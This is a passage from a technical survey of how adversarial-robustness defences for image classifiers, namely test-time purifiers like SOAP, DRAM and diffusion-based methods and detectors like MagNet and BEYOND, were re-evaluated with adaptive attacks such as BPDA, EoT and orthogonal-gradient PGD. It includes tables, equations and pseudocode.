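    for each k in S:                      # S = {K} gives plain BPDA
        g = g + gradient of L_c(F(z), y) with respect to z, at z = z_k
g = g / (m * size of S)

x_next = x_t + alpha * sign(g)
x_next = clip(x_next, x - eps, x + eps)   # stay within the budget
x_next = clip(x_next, 0, 1)               # stay a valid image
```

The label $y$ appears only in the classification loss, and the purifier runs as it would in deployment. Auto-PGD replaces the fixed step size $\alpha$ with its own schedule.

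If each of the $K$ purifier steps processes $V$ views of the image, one attack iteration takes about $m(KV + |S|)$ forward and backward passes, compared with one for PGD on the static model. For the reverse attack, with 40 steps, four views and 16 random runs, this is $16 \times (160 + 1) = 2{,}576$ passes. SOAP needs 110 passes for purification alone, so 1,000 attack iterations require more than 110,000 passes per image.

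Evaluators have found ways to reduce the computation an attack needs. Against HD, a defence that normally takes 20 steps, Croce and colleagues computed the perturbations on a five-step version and then tested them on the full one. Others reduce the number of iterations, runs or test inputs. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a purifier for images, uses 50 iterations and 15 random runs, or 750 executions of the defence per image. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses 20 iterations and eight runs on only 240 recordings, and attributes these limits to the computation required. With settings this small, a high score may reflect an attack that stopped early, so a defence that requires a lot of computation can look more robust than it is.

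### Nine defences, re-evaluated

Besides SOAP, the reverse attack, AID-Purifier and ATLD+, Croce and colleagues tested five defences that work in other ways.

- SODEF, by Kang and others, adds a layer that solves a differential equation designed to settle at stable points.
- Closed-loop control, by Chen, Li and Zhang, adds corrections to a network's activations to reduce a reconstruction error.
- HD, by Wu and others, changes the image to raise the classifier's loss summed over all classes.
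- The anti-adversary defence, by Alfarra and others, changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence in its first prediction.
- ADP, by Yoon and others, removes noise from the image with a generative model.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The L-infinity budget is 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255. "Time" is the time taken to classify an image, relative to the static model.

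| Defence | Time | Attack | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | Transferred APGD | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | APGD, BPDA | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| HD | 46× | Transferred APGD, BPDA, EoT | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | RayS | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| SOAP | 518× | APGD, averaged BPDA | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD+ | 4× | APGD | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
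| AID-Purifier | 40× | APGD, BPDA | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Reverse attack | 407× | APGD, BPDA, EoT | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| ADP | 176× | APGD, EoT | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

SODEF, HD, the anti-adversary defence, AID-Purifier and the reverse attack all start from a static model that is already robust. None of the five improved on its static model, and four scored below it. The other four defences started from static models with almost no robustness and improved on them, but only ADP gained more than six points.

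No single attack was best against every defence. Croce and colleagues chose RayS, which needs only the predicted label, for the anti-adversary defence because that defence raises the classifier's confidence in its own prediction, which flattens the loss without changing the decision. Auto-PGD examples transferred from the static model lowered the accuracy of both the defended and the undefended classifier further, to 63.7%.

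### SOAP and closed-loop control

Croce and colleagues tested the label-consistency version of SOAP with the ResNet-18 that Shi and colleagues had released. On the first 1,000 test images, accuracy after purification was 83.7% without an attack and 54.5% under FGSM transferred from the static model, slightly above the published 51.02%. They then ran Auto-PGD for 1,000 iterations with the averaged form of BPDA and perturbations of at most 8/255, and accuracy fell to 3.7%.

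Their attack did not try to keep the self-supervised loss low, and they don't report the loss on the images that fooled the model. The perturbations may have kept it low enough to leave the purifier little to correct, or may have raised it and led the purifier to a wrong answer.

Unlike SOAP, Chen, Li and Zhang's defence makes corrections at each layer of the network. At layer $i$, it adds a vector $u_i$ to the activations. Gradient descent chooses $u_i$ to reduce the gap between the activations and a reconstruction of them compressed by principal component analysis or a small autoencoder. Chen, Li and Zhang argued that an adaptive attack would have to drive every $u_i$ to zero, and that the gradient of this optimisation was too difficult to calculate.

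Croce and colleagues did not need that gradient. They ran the defence to obtain the optimised corrections $u^*$, held them fixed, and differentiated only the final forward pass:

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\,\frac{du^*}{dx} \;\approx\; \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\bigg|_{u = u^*} .$$

This is the same approximation as BPDA with the identity, applied to activations instead of pixels. With it, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 9.5%, compared with 34.5% as a transfer attack, and 100 iterations of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 5.6%.

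This re-evaluation is less exact than the SOAP re-evaluation. Chen, Li and Zhang claimed 50% at 2/255, but they released no trained models and left some settings undocumented. Croce and colleagues therefore trained their own ResNet-20 and searched for settings that came close to the published results. The 34.5% in the "Claimed" column comes from their reproduction. The original paper reported only 11% at 8/255, so the defence was weak at the standard budget even under its designers' attack.

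### AutoAttack and the clean images it returns

Several of the inflated claims came from running AutoAttack on the static model and passing the resulting images to the defence. As with the reverse attack's published score, many of the "attacked" images were clean, because AutoAttack by default returns the original image if the attack fails or if the static model already misclassifies the image.

Let $a$ be the static model's accuracy under AutoAttack. The defended system's score on the transferred images is then

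$$a\,p + (1 - a)\,q ,$$

where $p$ is the share of the surviving images that the defence classifies correctly and $q$ is the same share for the rest. The surviving images arrive clean, and they are ones that the static model classifies correctly even under attack, so $p$ should be close to 1. The score therefore starts near $a$, and every other image that the defence gets right adds to it. A test like this can hardly ever show that a defence makes a classifier less robust.

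For the SODEF results in the last column, Croce and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on the static model for 100 iterations with each of three losses. They kept the perturbations with the highest loss, even if these did not fool the static model, and counted an attack as successful if any of them fooled SODEF.

| Budget | Static model, AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
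|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| L2, 0.5 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 58.2 |

An apparent gain of seven points became a small loss, even though both attacks targeted only the static model. In the L-infinity row, if $p$ is 1, a $q of about 15% is enough to produce a gain of seven points. On one robust classifier, HD scored 69.2% against the default AutoAttack output and 65.9% against the highest-loss perturbations.

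Perturbations that fail on the static model are still worth transferring to the defended model, because the purifier also changes the image. A failed perturbation often leaves the image near the decision boundary, and the purifier's correction may then move it across.

### The reverse attack and AID-Purifier

The reverse attack lost much less robustness than SOAP because most of its robustness came from the underlying adversarially trained classifier. Croce and colleagues used the released code and kept its 40 steps and four views, but reduced the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit on one graphics processor. They acknowledge that smaller batches may weaken the defence. Their transfer attacks still gave results close to the published figures: 67.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 67.79%, and 63.9% under Auto-PGD, compared with 63.83%.

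Under the same Auto-PGD attack, the static model scored 59.4%, so the repair still appeared to add 4.5 points. When the attack accounted for the repair, using BPDA and 16 random runs, accuracy fell to 58.4%. With a fixed seed, it was 56.4%, three points below the static model. The repair itself seems to lower accuracy slightly, and the randomness hides part of that loss, either by protecting some images or by making the attacker's gradients noisier.

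The one-point difference between 58.4% and 59.4% is weak evidence that the repair made the classifier weaker. On a test set of 1,000 images, the size Croce and colleagues used for several of the other defences, it would amount to ten images. It is reasonable to conclude only that the repair gave no measurable gain. Both figures are upper bounds on robustness, and the one for the defended system probably has more room to fall because attacks on static models are well developed.

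Because the defence takes its negatives from the batch, Croce and colleagues let the attacker alter every image in it. To check whether this was unfair, they wrote a version with separate negatives that the attacker could not see. In that version, the repair did not improve on the static model even under transfer attacks. This suggests that the original gain depended on comparing attacked images with each other, though the reimplementation may have differed in other ways.

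Croce and colleagues tested AID-Purifier on three datasets and found the gap between transferred and direct attacks on all of them. One of the datasets, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers.

| Model and attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 49.3 | 23.3 | 10.5 |
| Defended, transferred attack | 56.0 | 32.3 | 62.0 |
| Defended, direct attack | 43.8 | 18.2 | 29.1 |

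On both CIFAR datasets, purification lowered the classifier's robust accuracy by about five points. On SVHN it seemed to help, but the static model there was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with more than 40% robust accuracy. A longer attack, with 1,000 iterations and ten restarts, also reduced the purified model's robust accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%.

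SOAP would give a user almost no protection against this attacker. A user who relied on the reverse attack would still have a classifier with a robust accuracy of about 58%, but would use 407 times the computation for robustness that the static model already provided.

### Responses and later defences

The designers of the nine defences answered questions from Croce and colleagues during the study, and none appears to have published a rebuttal. Some went on to develop related methods, including Chen, Li and Zhang, who extended closed-loop control in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022). Their main results assume an "oblivious" attacker, who has the static model but knows nothing about the corrections, and they leave the white-box attack to an appendix. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the corrections raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from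 48.72% to 66.61%. This is again a transfer attack. By default, AutoAttack leaves an image unchanged if the attack fails or the static model already misclassifies it, so with those settings about two thirds of the images (48.72% and 17.61% respectively) would have reached the defence unperturbed.

Several of the researchers who developed the reverse attack later worked on *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2023), which replaces the single constraint of earlier methods with many constraints across the image. These constraints are based on equivariance, the property that transforming an image should transform the network's features in a matching way. More constraints might leave an attacker fewer directions to exploit, but only an attack on the whole system can test that.

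DRAM does not seem to have been independently re-evaluated. Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, another version of the DRAM paper, tested it with a joint-loss attack and raised the weight on the autoencoder's loss from 0 to 6. They found that accuracy rose with the weight, as it had for Mao and colleagues, and concluded that DRAM was robust to adaptive attacks. The paper cites Croce and colleagues in a list of work on adapting a model's weights at test time, but it includes no attack on the repair step.

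Nothing in DRAM's design prevents such an attack. An evaluator could run the repair, take the classifier's gradient at the repaired image, and average over the autoencoder's random masks. Both of DRAM's main results are doubtful until someone runs this attack, especially since they resemble cases that have already failed. Its 21-point gain on a standard ResNet50 came from a static model with no robustness, like SOAP's, and its gain of just under three points on an adversarially trained ResNet50 is smaller than the gain the reverse attack lost.

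Designers of newer purifiers more often test them with BPDA. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 78.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for its masked-autoencoder version, under BPDA with an EoT setting of 20. This is a much better test than a joint-loss attack, but DISCO also had published BPDA results before an attack with direct gradients reduced its robust accuracy to zero.

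## Attacking detectors that use reconstruction or consistency

To get past a detector, an attacker needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. With $\hat y(x)$ for the predicted class, $S(x)$ for the score and $t$ for the threshold, the share of test images for which such a perturbation exists is

$$A(t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ and } \ S(x+\delta) \le t\}\Big].$$

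Defenders usually set the threshold $t$ from clean images alone. They choose a false-positive rate, say 5%, and set $t$ to the score that 5% of clean images exceed. The detection rate is the share of attacked images that score above $t$. Many papers also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

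A detector whose rates sound good can still perform poorly in practice when attacks are rare. If 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate catches nine of them but also rejects about 500 clean images.

A detection rate also applies only to the attack used to measure it. If an attack fools the classifier on every image and the detector catches 90% of the results, then $A(t)$ is at least 10%. It could be close to 100% if the attacker did not try to keep the score low.

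### Reconstruction error in MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed a defence built from autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input from a simplified internal version of it. The autoencoders were trained only on clean images, so they should reproduce clean images almost exactly but change unusual ones more. Each detector scores an image $x$ by its reconstruction error, $\|x - AE(x)\|$. Meng and Chen recommend using two detectors, one with the L1 norm (the sum of absolute differences) and one with L2.

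Some adversarial examples have a small reconstruction error, so MagNet also compares the classifier's output on the image with its output on the reconstruction, and rejects the image if they differ too much. An image that passes every detector is then purified by one more autoencoder, the reformer, and the classifier receives only the reformer's output.

Meng and Chen report that MagNet kept accuracy on handwritten digits above 99% under nine of ten attacks when the attackers did not know its parameters. They did not claim that it would withstand an attacker who knew everything. In their own test, an attack on the classifier and reformer together defeated the reformer every time.

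In response, they trained many autoencoders and picked one at random when the system runs, much as a cipher relies on a secret key. During training, they added a term that penalises the autoencoders for resembling each other. Against an attacker who knew the design but not which autoencoder was picked, the system's accuracy rose from zero to 80%. The defence requires that an adversarial example made for one autoencoder rarely works on another.

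Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested that requirement. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and looked for a perturbation that would get past all of their copies:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x+\delta)\big) + d \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x+\delta) - \tau_j,\, 0\big).$$

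Here $R_j$ is a local reformer, $D_j$ a local detector's score and $\tau_j$ its threshold. The loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier assigns the reformed image to the target class by a small margin, which helps the result transfer. The last term is a thresholded penalty like the one in the repaired joint-loss attack. A binary search chooses $c$ and $d$ together. The attack set its local thresholds to reject 1% of clean images, while the real defender rejected only 0.1%, so a perturbation that passed the local detectors had some slack against the defender's thresholds.

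The attack on MagNet succeeded on 99% of the digits and 100% of the CIFAR-10 images. It needed larger perturbations than attacks on the unprotected classifier, but they were still tiny. The average L2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, a distortion of 0.45 changes each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by about two brightness levels out of 255.

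An attacker may be able to evade MagNet without knowing it is in use. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports doing so with perturbations computed on the unprotected classifier. The attack keeps their L1 norm small, which tends to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. MagNet still defended against the original L2 attack in that setting, so its early results depended partly on which attacks its designers had tried.

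### Ten detectors and the cost of evading them

Carlini and Wagner applied the same kind of attack more widely in their study of ten detectors, the source of the principal-component results above. They tested each detector against an attacker unaware of it, one with full knowledge of it, and one who knew the method but had to train a substitute. Six detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the unaware attacker. The attacker with full knowledge beat all ten.

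Most of these detectors are not self-supervised, and several learn from labelled examples of attacks. They are still a useful comparison for MagNet, because the study measured how much more the attacker had to change the original image to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

| Detector | Data | L2 distortion, classifier only | L2 distortion, classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
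| Separate network trained on attacked images | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that examines the classifier's activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of features within the predicted class | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| MagNet | Digits | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The detector that examines activations caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, which was not adapted to evade the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of adversarial images and rejected 28% of clean ones.

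The density detector increased the distortion needed for evasion the most. It measures how close an image's last-layer features are to those of training images with the same predicted label. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner found an ordinary adversarial example, then started a second search from there to raise the density to the training set's median. At the resulting distortion of 3.81, people can begin to notice something wrong with the digit. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even without evasion, because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density score than the original images. A detector's gain on handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence that it will help on photographs.

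### Reconstruction from the predicted class

MagNet's autoencoder reproduces an image without considering what the classifier thinks it shows. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, tied the reconstruction to the prediction. Their classifier represents each class by a capsule, a group of units whose joint activity describes an object of that class. The decoder receives only the winning class's capsule. If an attack makes the classifier read a 4 as a 0, the decoder has to rebuild the picture from a description of a 0, and the result should look little like the input. With $r_k(x)$ for the reconstruction from the capsule of class $k$, the score is

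$$S(x) = \|x - r_{\hat y(x)}(x)\|_2 .$$

This fixes a weakness in ordinary reconstruction losses. In the invented three-coordinate example, the attacker changed the label by moving along a direction that the autoencoder reproduced perfectly. Here, changing the label also changes the reconstruction, so the attacker has to find an image that the decoder can reconstruct as a member of the wrong class.

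Qin and colleagues tested their own detector with a "reconstructive attack", which searches for inputs that both receive a wrong label and have a low reconstruction error. The attack produced adversarial examples that the detector accepted, but it succeeded much less often than attacks that only had to fool the classifier. Capsule networks also did better than convolutional networks with the same kind of decoder.

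The attack's success depended heavily on how similar the two classes look. Some of the perturbed images had started to look like the target class to a person, and Qin and colleagues suggest that these are no longer adversarial examples in the usual sense. That would be a real achievement for the detector, because an attacker who has to make a 4 look like a convincing 9 has gained little. But a low success rate can also mean that an attack with two aims was poorly optimised, as with the joint-loss attacks on purifiers. An attack's failures are evidence for the detector only if the attack was well optimised, and this attack was developed by the detector's own designers.

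### Consistency among augmented copies

Another group of detectors checks whether the prediction stays the same when something else changes. One of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study runs the classifier 30 times with random units switched off (dropout) and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. It caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, better than most of the others.

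Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it also did badly. They combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, as they had for other detectors, but the defence still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They attributed this to the variation score, which depends on the network's probabilities. These can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight in the attack suited the whole search. They then used a different attack for this detector, without the combined function. An evaluator who stopped at the first attempt would have reported that the defence was fairly robust.

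He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, proposed a detector called BEYOND that uses augmented copies of the image instead of random units. It makes 50 altered copies, the image's "neighbours", and passes them to a second network trained by self-supervision. It then applies two checks:

- **Label consistency.** Enough neighbours must receive, from the second network, the label that the main classifier gave the original image.
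- **Representation similarity.** Enough neighbours must have features close to those of the original image, measured by cosine similarity.

BEYOND accepts an input only if it passes both of the detector's checks. The thresholds are set on clean images so that 5% of them are wrongly flagged. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, BEYOND caught 82.80% of PGD examples and 93.42% of AutoAttack examples when the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector.

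For an attacker who knows the detector, He and colleagues used the objective

$$\min_\delta \; \mathcal{L}_c(x+\delta, y_t) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(C(a_i(x+\delta)), y_t\big) - \alpha\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos\big(r(a_i(x+\delta)),\, r(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the class the attacker wants, $a_i$ produces the $i$th neighbour, $C$ is the second network's classifier and $r$ its features. The three terms fool the main classifier, make the neighbours agree with it, and keep the neighbours' features together. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 90.58% with $\alpha = 0$, fell to 88.49% with $\alpha = 1$, and rose to 94.37% with $\alpha = 100$. He and colleagues took $\alpha = 1$ as the strongest setting.

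This is again a weighted sum with one weight for every image. He and colleagues also ran the orthogonal-gradient attack, which avoids the sum, and the results were very different. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which that attack failed. Bryniarski and colleagues had already broken the first four detectors listed. Trapdoor plants decoy weaknesses in the classifier, DLA examines the classifier's activations, SID checks for disagreement with a second classifier, and SPAM uses statistics designed to find hidden messages in images.

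| Detector | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 |
| DLA | 62.60 | 0.00 | 28.20 |
| SID | 6.90 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| SPAM | 1.20 | 0.00 | 38.00 |
| BEYOND | 88.38 | 13.80 | 48.20 |
| BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier | 96.30 | 94.50 | 97.80 |

BEYOND did better than the other four, and at a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, it still stopped most attacks. But at 8/255, the attack succeeded on 86% of images. Even with a threshold that rejects half of all clean images, BEYOND stopped fewer than half of the attacks. He and colleagues acknowledge that large perturbations can bypass BEYOND and add that people notice them more easily, but 8/255 is the standard budget for CIFAR-10. The figures in the table cover only orthogonal steps, and selective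 steps can be stronger.

The last row is the most impressive result and the hardest to interpret. An attacker facing an adversarially trained classifier has to use much more of the budget to change the label, which could leave too little to pass the two checks. The 94.50% figure includes rejected images as failed attacks, so it is not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy. We would need an independent attack on the combined system to establish whether the gain is as large as it looks.

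### Does evading one check defeat the other?

He et al. attribute BEYOND's strength to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. Changing the neighbours' labels takes a large perturbation, because augmentation weakens the perturbation, but keeping the features similar takes a small one. The gradients for the two aims should then cancel each other out.

They found that, with a step size of 0.01, the rate of conflict between the two gradients fell from 55.65% to 48.54% as the budget increased. If a conflict means that the gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, these rates are about what chance would produce, because unrelated gradients would disagree at about half of the pixels and exactly opposite gradients at all of them.

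Unrelated gradients are close to perpendicular, which is the easiest case for an orthogonal attack. If the components are roughly normally distributed, disagreement at 55.65% of pixels corresponds to an angle of about 100°, and removing the conflicting part of one gradient shortens it by less than 2%. Signed steps on a plain sum handle such disagreements much less well. The measured conflict may therefore explain why the weighted attack performed poorly, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a better attack.

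The theoretical argument for BEYOND has a related weakness. Let $\varepsilon$ be the change that the perturbation causes in the image's features, and $m$ the change that it causes in a neighbour's features after augmentation. The distance between image and neighbour grows by roughly $\|\varepsilon - m\|$. He and colleagues assume that $m$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, because augmentation weakens adversarial perturbations, and conclude that the distance must grow. But an adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that survives the augmentation. If it changes the features of the image and its neighbours equally, then $\varepsilon = m$ and the distance does not grow. The argument does not rule out this attack, because its assumption excludes the case.

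Hu and others (2019) based an earlier detector on the supposed conflict. They reasoned that an adversarial example is either close to a decision boundary, so random noise will change the prediction, or far from it, so a further attack will need many steps to change the label. They expected natural images to be stable under noise and still easy to attack. The detector therefore rejects an image if its prediction changes too much under noise or if an attack on it takes too many steps.

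Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined this detector and twelve other defences. Hu and others had tried an adaptive attack that summed four loss terms. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 32% with a different classification loss. Tramèr and colleagues thought the gap suspiciously large and found that the implementation left out the sign operation in PGD, so the attack barely changed the input when the classifier was confident. The detector used the same implementation to count steps.

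Their own attack has no combined loss. It starts from a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$ and searches the straight line between $x'$ and the original image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)\,x .$$

1. Run 100 steps of PGD to find $x'$, which is stable under noise but too far from the boundary.
2. Test the midpoint of the current interval of $\alpha$ against both criteria.
3. If the point is stable but too far from the boundary, move towards $x$. If it is close enough but unstable, move back towards $x'$.
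4. Stop when it passes both tests. If it fails both, find a new $x'$ and begin again.

The published description swaps the ends of the interval, which would move the search in the wrong direction, so anyone reimplementing the attack should follow the geometry. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples. Moving along the line made one criterion easier to meet and the other harder, but both usually held on some stretch of it. Such a conflict is a defence only if no input within the budget meets both criteria.

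Some detectors remain partly robust under adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked two versions of a defence by Yin and others, which adversarially trains a separate detector for each class. The designers' attack raised the scores of every wrong class, but evading the defence only requires a high score for the class the classifier predicts. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time, which cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other, with 5% false positives. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about another percentage point.

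### Masked reconstruction and DRAM's statistical test

DRAM, whose repair step came up earlier, also uses its masked autoencoder as a detector. Tsai and colleagues compare the autoencoder's losses on incoming images with its losses on clean images, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_s |G_{\text{clean}}(s) - G_{\text{new}}(s)| ,$$

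where $G(s)$ is the share of losses at or below $s$. A large gap gives a small p-value, meaning that two samples from the same source would rarely differ so much. Tsai and colleagues write that they reject samples when the p-value exceeds a threshold, which is probably a slip, since a high p-value means that the samples look alike.

On ImageNet, DRAM detected an average of about 82% of attacked samples across eight attacks, compared with 74% when the same test used rotation prediction and 52% when it used a contrastive loss. DRAM's rate was 98.37% for PGD at 16/255 but only 59.00% and 57.39% for the two L2 attacks. All these rates were measured at a false-positive rate of 20%, which means the system also rejects one in five clean samples.

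It is also unclear what a "sample" is. The test compares collections of losses, so one decision may cover a whole batch. The published rates for the two self-supervised baselines also suggest this, because 14 of the 16 are multiples of 1/196, and 50,000 test images split into 196 batches of up to 256. DRAM's own rates do not fit this pattern. If its decisions do cover batches, they are much easier than decisions about single images, and an attacker who puts one adversarial image among 255 clean ones would hardly change the distribution of losses.

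Testing a whole set of images at once can also fail. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied applied a different statistical test to sets of images. It did not detect that a set of 100 digits consisted entirely of adversarial examples, and it also failed on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though the attacker did not try to evade it.

Tsai and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy under their joint-loss attack but not how many of the images the detector caught, even though a lower autoencoder loss should help an image pass. There is therefore no detection rate under this attack to compare with DRAM's 82%. An evaluator could measure one by running the orthogonal attack on the masked loss, averaged over random masks, and keeping the same detection threshold.

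### DEFUSE and an attack on its reconstruction

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) takes a rather different approach to reconstruction and targets backdoors. An attacker who tampers with an encoder's training can make it produce the features of a class the attacker chooses when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch. Without the trigger, the encoder behaves normally.

DEFUSE takes the suspect encoder's features $f(x)$ and asks a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, to draw an image $G(f(x))$ from them. If a photograph of a dog carries a trigger for "banana", the drawing may show a banana. A separate reference encoder $\phi$ then measures whether the drawing and the original have the same content:

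$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(G(f(x)))\big).$$

A low similarity marks the image as suspicious. In one comparison across three kinds of backdoor, the AUROC was between 0.902 and 0.997.

Chen and colleagues attacked this similarity directly, running 20 steps of PGD to maximise $s(x+\delta)$ with a budget of 16/255 and passing gradients through the whole image generator. This is closer to an end-to-end attack than anything Tsai and colleagues tried on DRAM's detector. The attack lowered the AUROC to 0.78, but adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 to the perturbed images brought it back to 0.90.

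The paper reports no attack on the version with noise. The 0.90 therefore measures how well perturbations survive a preprocessing step that the attacker did not know about when making them. An adaptive attacker would use EoT to include the noise in the attack. Until someone does this, 0.78 is the relevant figure for an attacker who knows the detector, and the paper's claim that DEFUSE effectively withstands white-box adaptive attacks goes beyond its evidence.

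The figure of 0.78 comes from only 50 images, which gives it a standard error of roughly 0.05. The attack also optimises only acceptance, with no term to keep the backdoor working. A perturbation could therefore raise the similarity by moving the encoder's features back from "banana" to "dog", which would evade the detector but undo the backdoor's effect. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the trigger still worked afterwards. A proper test would maximise $s$ while keeping the features near the attacker's target.

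### From robust detection to robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection has only a limited advantage over classification, even though a detector only has to flag a bad input, not recover its correct label. Given a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$, anyone with unlimited computing power could build a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

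Let $f$ be a classifier with a detector attached, so that $f(x)$ is either a class or a rejection. We call $f$ robust on a clean image $x$ with label $y$ if it labels $x$ as $y$ and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either answers $y$ or rejects. The new classifier $g$ never rejects. Given an input $z$, it searches the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ until it finds one that $f$ accepts, and returns $f$'s label for that image.

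Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ to $z$, by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and $f$ accepts it. Whatever image $u$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|u - x\| \;\le\; \|u - z\| + \|z - x\| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \;=\; \epsilon .$$

Since $f$ accepts $u$ and is robust within $\epsilon$ of $x$, it must label $u$ as $y$, so $g$'s output is correct. Therefore $g$ is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on every image where $f$ is robust at $\epsilon$.

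This classifier is impractical to run because it has too many images to check. With a search radius of 4/255, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates can take up to nine values, which makes about $10^{2931}$ images. The proof therefore leaves open the possibility that efficient robust detection is easier than efficient robust classification. Purification resembles a fast, unreliable version of $g$, since it also searches near the input for an image with an acceptable score and then classifies that image.

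Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims for 13 detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any then known. Readers can do the same check by starting with all the test images and subtracting the clean images that the classifier gets wrong, those that the detector rejects and those on which the attack succeeds.

DRAM, for example, misses 1.6% of images attacked with PGD at 16/255 and rejects 20% of clean ones. A standard ResNet50 misclassifies about 24% of clean ImageNet images. If DRAM judged each image separately and its detection rate held for every possible attack, subtracting these three error rates would leave at least 54% of images, and a classifier with that robust accuracy at 8/255 would have to exist. The adversarially trained ResNet50 in the same paper has 20.38% accuracy under PGD at that budget. The 98% detection rate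 much more likely applies only to attackers who ignore the detector.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. BEYOND detects 93.42% of AutoAttack examples at 8/255. With a CIFAR-10 classifier that gets 8.47% of clean images wrong, that rate would imply a robust accuracy of about 80% at 4/255. This is plausible, since the best adversarially trained classifier in He and colleagues' tests scores 66.20% at 8/255 and 92.23% on clean images. The reduction would therefore not have flagged BEYOND's result, yet BEYOND scored 13.80% under the orthogonal attack.

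## Purification by generative models

SOAP and the reverse attack repair an image by following the gradient of a self-supervised loss. Other purifiers use a generative model, which learns from unlabelled images what ordinary images look like and can produce new ones. Given an attacked photograph of a frog, the model should return a similar, natural-looking picture without the perturbation. Diffusion models, now the usual choice, make a classifier far more robust than SOAP did, but much less robust than their designers first reported.

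### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. It goes through the image in order, replacing each pixel with the most probable value close to the original. Song and colleagues dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems by using BPDA. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, compared with a claimed 46%, at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

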